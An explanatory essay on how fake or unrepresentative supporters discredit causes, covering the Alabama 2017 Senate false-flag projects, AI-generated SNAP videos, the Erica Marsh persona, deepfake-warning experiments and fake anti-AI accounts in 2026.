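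People usually judge a group by the members they see, and online they mostly see the ones who post a lot. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, explains that research has repeatedly found that a tiny minority of very active users write most political content while everyone else watches. Suppose 1,000 people in the shopkeeper's town post in favour of the bicycle lane. Of these, 970 are polite and post once a week, and 30 are rude and post 20 times a week. Only 3% of the supporters are rude, but they write 600 of the 1,570 posts, or 38%. A neighbour who assumes that the share of rude supporters matches the share of rude posts will overestimate it by a factor of more than twelve.

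Popularity can distort the sample in the same way. People with many friends or followers appear in many other people's circles, so almost everyone sees more of them than their numbers justify. This follows from the "friendship paradox", which is that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. If popular people behave unusually, everyone else gets a wrong idea of what is normal. *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) uses this to explain why students overestimate how much their peers drink, and notes that telling people the true rates has reduced binge drinking. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) raise similar concerns about social media in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, whose title compares social media to a mirror that distorts people's view of social norms.

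In three studies with 1,090 Americans, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found that participants thought, on average, that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments and that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news (*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*). Hedrih (2026) reports in *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online* that the true figures were between 3% and 8.5%.

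These results only partly support the third step. Lee and colleagues asked about all the users of a platform, not about feminists or cyclists. Someone who thinks that 43% of Reddit users are vile has little reason to single out cyclists when one of them is vile there, and may just think worse of Reddit. The shopkeeper needs her to believe that cyclists are worse than other people, and a stereotype helps with that. The people who wrote the #EndFathersDay tweets copied the stereotype of the man-hating feminist, which their audience already had in mind.

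Critics then skew the sample further by choosing which posts to share, so other people see screenshots of the ugly posts but not the hundreds of ordinary ones. Hardly anyone followed @ANTIFA_US, and almost everyone who read its tweet saw it because someone angry or frightened had shared it.

A movement without leaders has trouble correcting the impression that hoaxes create. The Red Cross can deny that an impostor speaks for it, but nobody can do that for feminism, and @antifachecker had to ask readers to take its word. Impersonation also takes less effort than it used to. The sociologist David Meyer pointed out in Fast Company's *White nationalists are using fake Antifa Twitter accounts to disrupt protests* (2020) that before the internet, anyone posing as a member of a movement had to attend planning meetings.

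### Weak men

A month before #EndFathersDay, Scott Alexander published *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. A "weak man" is a bad argument that opponents pick out because it is easy to beat. Unlike a straw man, it is one that a few unrepresentative people really make.

Alexander begins with a quarrel on the blogging site Tumblr. Alice says she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth, who diagnosed herself after careful research, is hurt. Alexander thinks Beth has something to fear, even though Alice attacked only frivolous people. If Alice succeeds, people who hear that Beth diagnosed herself will picture someone frivolous.

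He makes the same point about religion. Atheists who keep refuting creationism may never have to refute anything else, because their audience comes to associate religion with a silly argument and stops listening to religious arguments. A Christian who accepts evolution then suffers from attacks on a belief she doesn't hold. In another example, a Jew in tsarist Russia hears everyone talking about a Jewish man who has murdered a Christian child. The story may be true, and nobody says that all Jews are murderers, but he has good reason to be uneasy about how people tell it. Alexander's "superweapon" is the bad associations that build up from such stories, which anyone can later use against any member of the group.

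He concludes that members of a group have to band together against attacks on their worst people, even people they disagree with. A fake supporter could then do extra damage, because a feminist who defended the #EndFathersDay tweets out of solidarity would have become a real example of what the hoaxers had invented. But many feminists disowned the tweets. One whom Alfonso quoted wrote that feminism meant equality, "not hating men".

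A weak man is a real supporter of an idea whose bad arguments or behavior opponents use to discredit it. Opponents normally have to find such a person, but if they invent a supporter, they can make him as weak as they like. Because he is invented, he is a straw man, but readers mistake him for a weak man.

Some people defended the #EndFathersDay hoax as satire. Spiked's *Operation Lollipop* (2014) compares it to the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax, in which the journal *Social Text* published a paper he had filled with nonsense. But Sokal's paper fooled the editors he was mocking, so it was evidence about their standards. Hudson and other Black feminists whom the 4chan users were mocking recognised the tweets as fake almost at once, and many of the people who fell for them were critics of feminism, including *National Review*.

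### When it is fair to judge an idea by its supporters

If, as Alexander argues, criticism of a group's worst members always harms the rest, then every group could claim protection from criticism, even groups that deserve to be criticized. People can sometimes learn something about a movement from a supporter's conduct, but how much they learn depends on how they came to see it.

Two hypothetical movements have 100,000 supporters each. In the decent one, 1 supporter in 1,000 is cruel, compared with 1 in 50 in the nasty one.

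| | Decent movement | Nasty movement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cruel supporters | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a randomly chosen supporter is cruel | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that an opponent who goes looking can find a cruel one | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Meeting a cruel supporter at random is strong evidence that a movement is nasty, because it is 20 times as likely to happen with the nasty movement. A cruel post is almost no evidence if an opponent searched for it or faked it, because an opponent can find or fake one however decent the movement is. Most posts on social media reach people by a route somewhere between a random encounter and an opponent's efforts, and readers can rarely tell which route it was.

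How other members react and what they say they believe are better evidence. Mark Bray, a historian of antifa quoted by FactCheck.org, thought that most if not all members supported militant self-defence against the police and the targeted destruction of property. It is therefore fair to object to antifa on those grounds, but the pictures of battered women gave no comparable reason to object.

A movement is also different from its claims. If a third of the lane's supporters were cruel, the lane would still prevent just as many accidents. Conduct does bear on a claim when people have to take the claim on trust. If the cycling campaign counted the accidents itself and someone caught it lying about other matters, residents would have good reason to doubt its count. Rudeness would give them much less reason, because rude people can still count accurately. Conduct also matters when a vote would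 give the people in question power, as it would if the council proposed letting the campaign decide which roads to close next. And when a doctrine tells its followers to beat their opponents, the violence of those who obey is a fair reason to criticize the doctrine.

None of these exceptions covers the woman who drives her father to the clinic. She needs to know whether she will still be able to stop outside, and she can't learn that from an insult. If a campaigner had written the insult, she might reasonably suspect that the campaigners hadn't thought about patients like her father.

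## The Alabama Senate race of 2017

People have more reason to judge a politician by his supporters than a bicycle lane by its supporters, because a politician in office may feel that he owes his supporters something. In 2017 two small groups of Democrats tried to use this against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in a special election for the US Senate in Alabama. "Dry Alabama" invented Moore supporters who wanted to ban alcohol. "Project Birmingham" made it look as if Russian bots (automated accounts) were backing him, according to an internal report.

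Moore was a former judge and a Christian conservative. During the campaign, women accused him of pursuing them when they were teenagers and he was a prosecutor in his thirties. He denied misconduct. In December his Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, beat him by 21,924 votes. The public learned of both projects about a year later, mainly from Scott Shane and Alan Blinder of *The New York Times*.

### Baptists against beer

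Dry Alabama was a Facebook page with pictures of car wrecks and videos of families ruined by drink. It appeared to be run by Baptist teetotallers. One tweet from its companion account read in part, "Make Alabama dry today and pray for Roy Moore" (The Washington Times, 2019).

Shane and Blinder (2019), in *2nd Effort at Social Media Fakery Is Uncovered in Alabama Race*, reported that progressive Democrats ran the page in the last two weeks of the campaign. Matt Osborne, an activist who helped conceive it, said that Alabama's business conservatives want alcohol to be legal, while its "culture-war conservatives" do not. The group used Facebook's advertising tools to reach the business conservatives, hoping to alarm them about what a Moore victory would bring.

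Like the Azov video, Dry Alabama relied on fear as much as dislike. A moderate Republican could like Baptists and still not want them to close the bars. There was little real danger of this, because Alabama's legislature and counties, not its U.S. senators, decide where people can buy alcohol. The page was also fairly civil. In WNYC Studios' *Progressive Activist Defends His Deceptive Tactics*, Osborne said the donors had forbidden homophobia and the raffling of an assault rifle. The page was meant to hurt Moore by making voters object to what his supporters wanted, so the experiments on insults are barely relevant to it.

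Osborne told WNYC that he had called the project a false flag from the start, and that the idea came from studying the Russians. He also played down the deception, saying that the links were real and that "the only deception was who we were". But that was the important part, because a Republican who knew that Jones's supporters had paid for the ads would have learned nothing from them about Moore's supporters. Osborne told the *Times* that he wanted such tactics banned, but that Democrats who gave them up alone would be "fighting with one hand tied behind your back".

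About 80% of the $100,000 budget went on Facebook ads. An anonymous participant told the *Times* that two donors in Virginia had put up the money. It passed through Investing in US, a fund for progressive causes, which later told the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that it had not created, placed or paid for any of the ads. Beth Becker, the consultant who handled the ad spending, said she did not think the group had "crossed any lines".

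Elizabeth BeShears, a Republican communications consultant, saw one of the ads and believed it. She posted a screenshot and joked that the advertisers had badly misjudged their audience, since her husband's family had recently backed an effort to make a county "wet". Osborne told the *Times* that BeShears was the perfect target. She voted for Jones out of disgust for Moore, and said she hadn't needed the ad to persuade her. The first two steps of the chain had worked on her, but she had no support for Moore left to withdraw.

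### Project Birmingham and the Russian followers

In October 2017, Moore's Twitter account suddenly gained about 20,000 followers. Moon (2017) reported in *Roy Moore’s Twitter account sees a Russian invasion* that most of them appeared to come from Russia. Moore's campaign said it had not paid for them and asked Twitter to investigate. It then blamed Jones, whose spokesman called the accusation a "disgusting and pathetic lie". Shane and Blinder later found no evidence that Jones had known of either project.

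*Americans Try to Imitate Online Russian Tricks in Alabama Senate Race* (2018) describes an internal report on Project Birmingham, which the reporters had obtained. "We orchestrated an elaborate 'false flag' operation," the report says, to plant the idea that a Russian botnet was amplifying Moore's campaign. It takes credit for "radicalizing Democrats with a Russian bot scandal" and cites press coverage of the followers. BuzzFeed News' *Alabama Dirty Tricksters Invited A New York Times Reporter* adds that, according to the report, the operation tied the bots to Moore's digital director so that he would appear to have bought them.

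The project also ran a Facebook page on which its operators posed as conservative Alabamians and tried to draw Republicans away from Moore. Mac Watson, a patio supply company owner running as a write-in candidate, contacted dozens of conservative pages, and only the operators of this one replied. They endorsed him to their 400 or so followers, and the page disappeared the day after the election.

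The money came from Reid Hoffman, the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn. BuzzFeed News reports that $750,000 of his money went to American Engagement Technologies, run by the former Obama administration official Mikey Dickerson, which spent about $100,000 of it on Project Birmingham. Hoffman apologised and said he had not known about the project. In *Truth and Politics* (2018), he called the fake accounts with Russian-sounding names the most disturbing part of the coverage. Dmitri Mehlhorn, the founder of Investing in US, at first said he was unaware of financing projects that used deception, and later wrote that "some tactics are beyond the pale". Dickerson declined to comment to the *Times*.

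Jonathon Morgan's involvement was the most awkward, because his cybersecurity company, New Knowledge, had just written a major report on Russian disinformation for the Senate. He told the *Times* that the work was a small experiment designed to have "almost no impact", and that the bot ruse "does not ring a bell". Morgan later wrote in *New Knowledge Research in Alabama* (2018) that his company had only tested how conservatives responded to mainstream news stories. He denied running a botnet and complained that another firm's report had confused his research with other people's activity. New Knowledge told the FEC that it had never seen the internal report, but a source told BuzzFeed News that Dickerson had presented the report as a collaboration with the company. A guest in an interview broadcast by BTPM (2019) said it was clear that nobody wanted to take responsibility for Project Birmingham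 by then.

Nobody has established who bought Moore's followers. The project's operators may have bought them, or may have noticed somebody else's bots and drawn attention to them. They may also have exaggerated their part in a story that would impress funders. Watson's Twitter following jumped from about 100 to about 10,000 around the time the Facebook page began promoting him, which is weak evidence that someone close to the project was buying followers. New Knowledge denied responsibility for that too, and even if someone close to the project did buy Watson's followers, that would not prove who bought Moore's.

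### Facebook and the election regulator

In December 2018, Facebook removed five accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour around the election, according to Associated Press' *Facebook suspends accounts over online tactics used in Alabama Senate race* (2018). A person briefed on the decision told the *Times* that Morgan's account was one of them. Jones said he was "as outraged as everyone else". Jones (2019) then asked the FEC to investigate. Alabama's attorney general did the same, having concluded that only the FEC had jurisdiction.

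After three years, the FEC voted 6–0 to dismiss the case. Its reasons, set out in its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022), were mostly about definitions. People who spend money independently of a campaign have to report it if their message expressly urges a vote for or against a candidate, and a crowd of Russian-looking followers does not do that. Watson probably did not count as a candidate, because there was too little evidence that he had raised or spent more than $5,000. New Knowledge did not have to register as a political committee because it was mainly a research company.

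The dismissal therefore doesn't clear anyone of running the bots or the fake pages. The FEC's lawyers had written in the *First General Counsel's Report* that New Knowledge, Morgan and Investing in US ran an extensive campaign "with the intent of influencing a federal election". The commissioners left the quoted clause out of the version they adopted.

### Reach, spending and the margin

Osborne and others have suggested that these efforts could have mattered in so close a race. The main figures are as follows:

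| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Jones's margin of victory | 21,924 votes |
| Ballots cast | More than 1.3 million |
| Write-in votes | More than 22,800 |
| Cost of the race, including primaries | About $51 million |
| Combined budget of the two projects | $200,000 |
| Claimed views of Dry Alabama's Facebook posts | 4.6 million |

Moore would have won if about 11,000 people, roughly one voter in 120, had voted for him instead of Jones. Nobody can rule out that the fake supporters caused a shift that small. But the same is true of every speech, advertisement and news story in the campaign, so the narrow margin doesn't show that any particular one decided the race.

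The reach figures do little to show whether the posts won votes. Osborne said that besides the 4.6 million views, the posts drew 97,000 likes, shares and similar responses, and that people watched the videos 430,000 times. A view may be only a glance, and one person can account for many views. He also told WNYC that the group had targeted three million people, more than twice as many as voted. He compared this with the usual cost of getting people to the polls and spoke of "pennies per vote", but the figure is about three cents per person targeted, and he had no count of votes won.

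Project Birmingham's Facebook page was much smaller. New Knowledge admitted spending $10,536 on Facebook ads, and Morgan wrote that the most popular posts got a few thousand likes at most. There were more write-in votes than Jones's margin of victory, and the internal report claimed that the project had driven some of them, but Watson got only a few hundred. Many of the others went to Jeff Sessions (who had previously held the seat), Condoleezza Rice, football coaches and Jesus Christ.

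The two projects together cost about 0.4% as much as the race itself, so a large effect is unlikely, although a cheap trick can occasionally do more than an expensive advertisement. Joe Trippi, an adviser to Jones, told the *Times* it was impossible that a $100,000 operation had an impact, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Moore, who had the opposite interest, said the tactics had violated every Alabama voter's right to a fair election (Alabama Political Reporter, *Moore*, 2019).

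The allegations against Moore are the biggest obstacle to measuring any effect the project had. According to BuzzFeed News, the internal report claimed that the project contributed to high Democratic turnout and had an "enormous effect" in lowering Republican turnout, but it gave no relevant data. The allegations alone could have produced the same pattern, since angry Democrats would turn out and embarrassed Republicans would stay at home or write in another candidate. The project also tried to provoke disgust among evangelical Christians over the allegations, the *Washington Post* reporter Craig Timberg said in the interview broadcast by BTPM, so it was pushing voters in the same direction as the news.

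Somebody could have separated the two by choosing at random which towns received the ads, but nobody reported doing so. Osborne said he aimed partly to gather data on whether such campaigns work, but his figures concern only the first step of the chain. Shane and Blinder thought Project Birmingham was probably too small to have had a significant effect. BeShears thought Dry Alabama probably had no significant effect either, because few voters were still undecided. They are probably right, but they were judging by the scale of the projects and the state of the race, because nobody had measured an effect.

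### Looking extreme and looking fake

Dry Alabama was meant to discredit Moore by making his supporters look extreme. It could work only if readers believed that real Baptists had written the posts, so a clumsy mistake could have spoiled it. The Russian followers discredited him by looking fake, which works only if people notice. Their Cyrillic names, which would have given away anyone posing as an Alabamian, gave onlookers a reason to think that Moore had bought his popularity or that Russia wanted him to win. This kind of trick relies on the fact that people usually assume fake accounts come from the side they praise.

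The shopkeeper could do the same to the cycling campaign. Suppose its page gained 5,000 followers overnight, nearly all apparently from abroad, and the local paper reported it. Even if none of these followers posted anything, residents might conclude that the campaigners were cheats, or that hardly anyone in the town wanted the lane. Extremity affects what people think an idea's supporters are like, but apparent fakery also affects how many supporters they think it has. The experiments on rude speakers and extreme protesters tested only the first effect.

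The two methods also depend on fooling different people. Dry Alabama targeted Republicans who might otherwise have voted for Moore. The internal report presents the bot scandal's effect on Democrats as a success, but most of them didn't support Moore to begin with. If the scandal helped Jones, it may have done so by getting his own voters to the polls, which would not be advocate backfire.

Exposure also affects the two tactics differently. Dry Alabama went unreported for a year, and Shane said in WNYC Studios' *Democrats Dirty Tricks Alabama Senate Race* that he learned of both projects only because insiders talked to him. If someone had exposed the page before the vote, Moore could have disowned it and complained of a dirty trick. The followers looked fake within days, but the reports that they were fake embarrassed Moore instead of helping him. He needed to show who had bought them, but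 his campaign accused Jones without evidence, and the accusation sounded like an excuse.

The story was believable partly because Americans were just learning about the real Russian operations of 2016. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2017) noted in November that Russian bots had reportedly joined the Twitter arguments over the allegations against Moore. Once people expect bots, an opponent can allege bot support without creating any fake accounts, as happened in 2026 when people dismissed American opponents of data centres as bots.

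## AI-generated videos of food-aid recipients, 2025

Dry Alabama needed donors, a consultant and a $100,000 budget to show voters its invented Baptists. By the autumn of 2025, people could make a video of an invented person talking by typing a short description into a generator such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo. The United States government shut down that October, and about 41 million Americans did not know whether they would receive their November food aid from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still widely known as food stamps. Recipients spend the aid with an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card. AI-generated videos of recipients spread on TikTok and other sites. Most showed Black women boasting about their benefits, screaming at staff when their cards failed, or stealing groceries.

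The AI-generated women fit the definition of a fake supporter only loosely, because they don't campaign for SNAP, although viewers may take them to speak for the people who depend on it. They also seem to show what the money pays for. A real woman selling her food stamps for cash would be evidence of fraud, whereas a cyclist's rudeness gives residents no information about traffic.

### Who made them

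Duke (2025), in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, traced one clip to a TikTok channel called what.if1411, which posted it on 28 October. In it, a reporter with a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviews a woman who says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells most of them. The channel labelled the video as AI-generated, but others copied it to other sites without the label. One TikTok post of the clip got nearly 500,000 views before it disappeared, according to AfroTech. A right-wing influencer with over 427,000 followers on X called the woman's story "an absolute SCAM".

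At least one maker of these videos was selling something. In July, months before the shutdown, an account called ai.viral_clips posted a video of a woman shouting that she could not pay for her six children's Happy Meals. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women Yelling* reproduces the caption, which invited viewers to follow a link and make a similar video. The clip went viral again when the shutdown threatened SNAP.

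Another account, impossible_asmr1, seems to have been looking for whatever would draw an audience. According to The Root's *Racist AI Videos of Black Women Complaining About Their EBT Cards*, Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos on social media, said the account began posting videos of women with EBT cards after eight failed posts and a three-month break. TikTok and other platforms let users earn money from interactions with their posts, so angry comments can earn them as much as admiring ones.

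There is much less evidence of a political aim. An account called noticingcrusader posted a video of a woman complaining that the loss of her card was "not what my ancestors fought for". The video is racist mockery, but Black Enterprise does not report whether whoever ran the account wanted to influence the argument about SNAP. None of these reports names the person behind any of the accounts, and a video's creator could have wanted both money and cuts to food aid.

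Political motives are easier to see among the people who shared the videos. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes a user who identified a video as fake and still urged others to share it, because it supported the user's views about SNAP fraud.

A video's message is also a poor guide to its maker's beliefs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a Pakistani Muslim who produced anti-Muslim AI content about Britain for income. Memes on his accounts called for all Muslims to be deported from Britain, and many of his Facebook videos got hundreds of thousands of views before Meta removed the accounts. Someone who only wants income isn't trying to discredit anyone, but viewers can't tell that from the video.

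The trick does not require AI. In August 2025 a real woman claimed on TikTok that her food aid had fallen from $4,300 a month to $19. Many commenters were furious with her, although Lead Stories (2025) found that the maximum for a family of seven was $1,571 and that she had previously described her rants as satire.

### Fox News's two versions

On 31 October, Fox News's website published an article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". It quoted several TikTok videos as real, including one of a woman who said she had seven children by seven different men. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that Fox then rewrote the article under the headline "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral". In a note at the bottom, Fox acknowledged that the earlier version had not mentioned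 that some videos appeared to be AI-generated. Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* criticised Fox for keeping the old web address and timestamp. By December, Fox had taken the article down.

Fox's correction may have introduced a new mistake. Both versions quoted a woman who said it was the taxpayer's responsibility to take care of her children. The second version said her video appeared to be AI-generated, according to Wilkins's *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*. But HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* reports that she was a real person and that someone had edited her video to hide that she was joking. If so, Fox's first version had also mistaken her joke for a sincere demand. Wilkins also corrected several of his own references to particular AI videos.

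### How viewers responded

Nearly two-thirds of the more than 3,000 people who commented on a TikTok video of the food stamp interview treated it as real, according to a *New York Times* analysis that used AI tools to help classify the comments. The Star republished the analysis as *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Hundreds of commenters called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms, and others attacked government aid.

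Two-thirds is close to the 70% assumed earlier for the shopkeeper's posts, but it may not apply to everyone who watched. If the analysis covered the post with nearly 500,000 views, there was fewer than one commenter per hundred views. People who believed the woman had more reason to post angry comments than those who suspected a fake, who may have scrolled past. The newspaper also could not tell whether inauthentic accounts had helped spread the videos.

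The comments are even weaker evidence that anyone turned against SNAP. Under one AI clip of a woman selling her benefits, a viewer wrote that this was why the government was taking SNAP away. Axios wrote that the videos had "seemingly" turned commenters against the programme, but nobody had asked those commenters for their views before they saw the videos. When others learned that the clips were AI-generated, some replied "But that is what is happening", according to an article republished by HR Law Canada. They apparently already believed that recipients behaved this way, so they probably didn't support SNAP much to begin with.

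### Erica Marsh, a persona made of text and photographs

Fake people presented almost entirely through text can reach a larger audience than the Atlanta clip did. The Twitter account "Erica Marsh" began in September 2022, and its profile described a proud Democrat who had worked on Joe Biden's presidential campaign and volunteered for the Obama Foundation. It gained more than 130,000 followers, according to The Independent's *‘Rage-baiting’ leftist Twitter account is probably fake, expert says*. Its posts compared Republicans to paedophiles and conservative Supreme Court justices to Nazis.

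In June 2023 the court struck down race-based affirmative action in university admissions. Marsh objected in a tweet that "no Black person will be able to succeed in a merit-based system". The tweet got more than 27 million views, over 50 times as many as the Atlanta woman's TikTok post. It was useful to opponents of affirmative action because it defended the policy by insulting the people the policy was meant to help. Conservatives cited such posts as examples of liberal extremism, although none of the reports measured how much of Marsh's audience was conservative.

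*The Washington Post* found no trace of Marsh in Washington's phone or voting records, and neither the Biden campaign nor the Obama Foundation had any record of her. Twitter suspended the account after the newspaper asked about it, according to The Hill's *Twitter suspends viral ‘Erica Marsh’ account*. CNN's Rosales and Timm-Garcia later reported in *How a real Trump supporter unknowingly became the face* that the woman in the photographs was a real Trump supporter who had not known about the account.

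Whoever ran the account may have wanted to embarrass liberals, but nobody has confirmed it. TheWrap's *Twitter Suspends Liberal Activist Account Suspected of Being a Bot* mentions another theory, that the operator was collecting data on users who interacted with the tweets. The operator may just have wanted attention, as some makers of the SNAP videos seem to have.

### What a face and a voice add

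Journalists could find the real person whose face Marsh's operator had to use, but there is no such person behind an AI-generated woman. Duke could show that the Atlanta interview was not on Fox 5's website and that a veteran of the station did not recognise the reporter, but the conclusive evidence was the original channel's own label.

The woman in a video doesn't need her own account. Shafiqah Hudson caught the #EndFathersDay impostors partly because their accounts were so new. The what.if1411 channel never claimed to be the woman from Atlanta, so its age and history couldn't show whether she existed. She had to be convincing for only 15 seconds, whereas Marsh had to stay in character for months.

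Video can also show which group a person belongs to without stating it. Marsh's profile had to say that she was a Democrat, but viewers of the SNAP clips immediately saw a poor Black mother and heard her speak in an exaggerated African American dialect. Many Americans already knew her as the "welfare queen", a stereotype that grew out of the case of Linda Taylor, a Chicago woman who defrauded the government in the 1970s. Ronald Reagan cited Taylor's crimes in his campaign speeches. In 2020, white people made up 44.6% of adult SNAP recipients and Black people 27%, according to HuffPost. A viewer who believes the stereotype may still think an invented recipient is typical.

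These advantages probably matter most at the second and third steps of the chain, when viewers decide whether the woman is real and whether she represents others. None of the reports tested this by comparing a video with the same words in a written post.

### Other invented people

Similar videos have targeted other groups. *The New York Times* describes an AI-generated TikTok video of a man in India cooking biryani with water from a gutter, which two former American officials cited as an example of videos denigrating Muslims. Its creator said it was AI-generated, and it carried a Sora watermark, but accounts on X and Facebook shared it as if it were real. Like the SNAP videos, it associated a group that some viewers already despised with disgusting behaviour.

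Some AI-generated videos dehumanise migrants without showing them behaving badly. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes videos of immigration officers leading Latino Walmart workers to a bus. 404 Media believes the account that posted them did so because Facebook's algorithm rewarded it.

In April 2026, PolitiFact counted 29.6 million views for at least 11 accounts that mostly posted AI-generated videos of American service members, some of them crying. Some videos were labeled as AI-generated, but commenters still seemed to think the soldiers were real. Because the videos appealed for sympathy, they are evidence only of how widely AI-generated videos can spread and whether viewers believe them.

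### Whether a warning removes the influence

Viewers can miss a label, so researchers have tested warnings that are harder to miss. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. In the first two, Americans watched a video in which an invented local official appeared to admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched one in which an invented vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

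The table shows how many people thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 175 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: bribe | 275 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat | 223 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the average rating on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty) was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, but this is a rough estimate because each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people.

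In the first experiment, 52 people read the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not explain the video's remaining influence. A better objection is that Carter was invented for the experiment, and participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, as people call a film character a murderer without thinking that anyone died. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

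They also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist. It lowered the average guilt rating to 0.73, almost as far as the specific warning did, without making people more likely to think this video was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched a real video of the confession. A general warning about fake SNAP videos might similarly make viewers doubt real recipients who describe losing their benefits.

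Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. A specific warning reduced viewers' belief that the politician was guilty, but their belief was still stronger than that of people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and this description together removed only about half of the video's effect.

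In the first of these experiments, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. The researchers expected British participants to trust the Indian accent less, but the participants found that version more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake. This may be because people notice flaws more easily in a familiar accent. That would fit the #EndFathersDay hoax, in which Black feminists noticed mistakes in dialect that outsiders missed. White viewers of the SNAP videos may have been at a similar disadvantage, though none of these studies tested that.

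People seem to remember warnings that a video is fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants recalled with high accuracy which statements came from videos labelled as deepfakes. But knowing that a video is fake doesn't necessarily protect the person in it. In a two-country experiment described by PsyPost, viewers found altered videos of politicians far less believable than genuine ones, yet fact-checks still did not fully repair the politicians' reputations.

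A warning might work better on the SNAP videos than on the hit-and-run video. Spearing and colleagues note that corrections often completely remove the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of someone. They suspect that their own warning left participants with no explanation of who was driving if the politician was not. But viewers who accept that the Atlanta woman was invented have no crime left to explain.

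Neither these experiments nor the reports on the SNAP videos measured support for food aid. Participants in the experiments judged the guilt or reputation of one person, and a viewer who condemns the woman from Atlanta still has to decide whether other recipients behave like her. According to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report cited by HuffPost, investigators had established fraud in about 14 of every 10,000 households receiving SNAP. Some fraud goes undetected, but the true rate would have to be more than 70 times as high for one household in ten to be cheating.

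## Fake accounts in the American dispute over AI, 2026

Nobody has traced the food-aid videos to a political organisation, but investigators did trace "John Doomer", an X account that posed as a furious critic of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. In June 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, linked it to Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for the AI industry. They linked a second account, "Doomers are dumb", to the same nonprofit. That one openly mocked the industry's critics. ("Doomer" is a nickname, usually an unkind one, for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.)

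That summer OpenAI and X also described accounts of Chinese origin that opposed data centres in the United States. This looks like astroturfing, since whoever ran the accounts apparently wanted the opponents of data centres to win. But other people used the discovery to dismiss Americans who really did oppose them.

### Why violent talk mattered that spring

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune (2026) reports that the gate caught fire but nobody was hurt. Police arrested the man about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break the glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building down. The authorities then found a manifesto that warned of humanity's "extinction" caused by AI and expressed an urge to commit murder.

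People soon began to argue about who else was to blame. The headline of an Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, also called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, faced questions. According to another article in Fortune (2026), Stop AI was already in trouble because a co-founder had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of its leaders during an internal dispute. RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) adds that police cited callers who said the co-founder had threatened to buy powerful weapons and kill OpenAI employees. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

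The same piece argues that apocalyptic talk about AI may itself have become dangerous, and that people with legitimate worries may have to tone it down. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agrees that words have power, but finds Altman's call for calm hollow because he had spent a decade warning about AI.

A fake violent critic of AI would have been easy to believe in that month, because readers had just seen news of an apparently real one and of alleged threats by a co-founder of a protest group. Anyone who already saw the movement as unstable had little reason to check whether an account with a rifle was genuine.

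### What John Doomer posted

Obsolete, a newsletter whose author is a critic of OpenAI, quotes Lorenz and Johnston's description of the John Doomer account. About two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, Doomer replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". Another post compared Altman to a caterpillar that kills insects and wears their body parts as armour. He called supporters of AI "assimilated" and said the AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. He also boasted of mailing dryer lint to tech companies to sabotage the ventilation of their data centres, though he said he sent it to their headquarters, which are offices.

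Some of the fake antifascist accounts of 2017 made the movement look ridiculous, and others made it look vicious. John Doomer did both, which probably made him less convincing to anyone who read several of his posts in a row. The lint makes the rifle look like a joke, but someone who saw only a screenshot of the rifle would not know about the lint.

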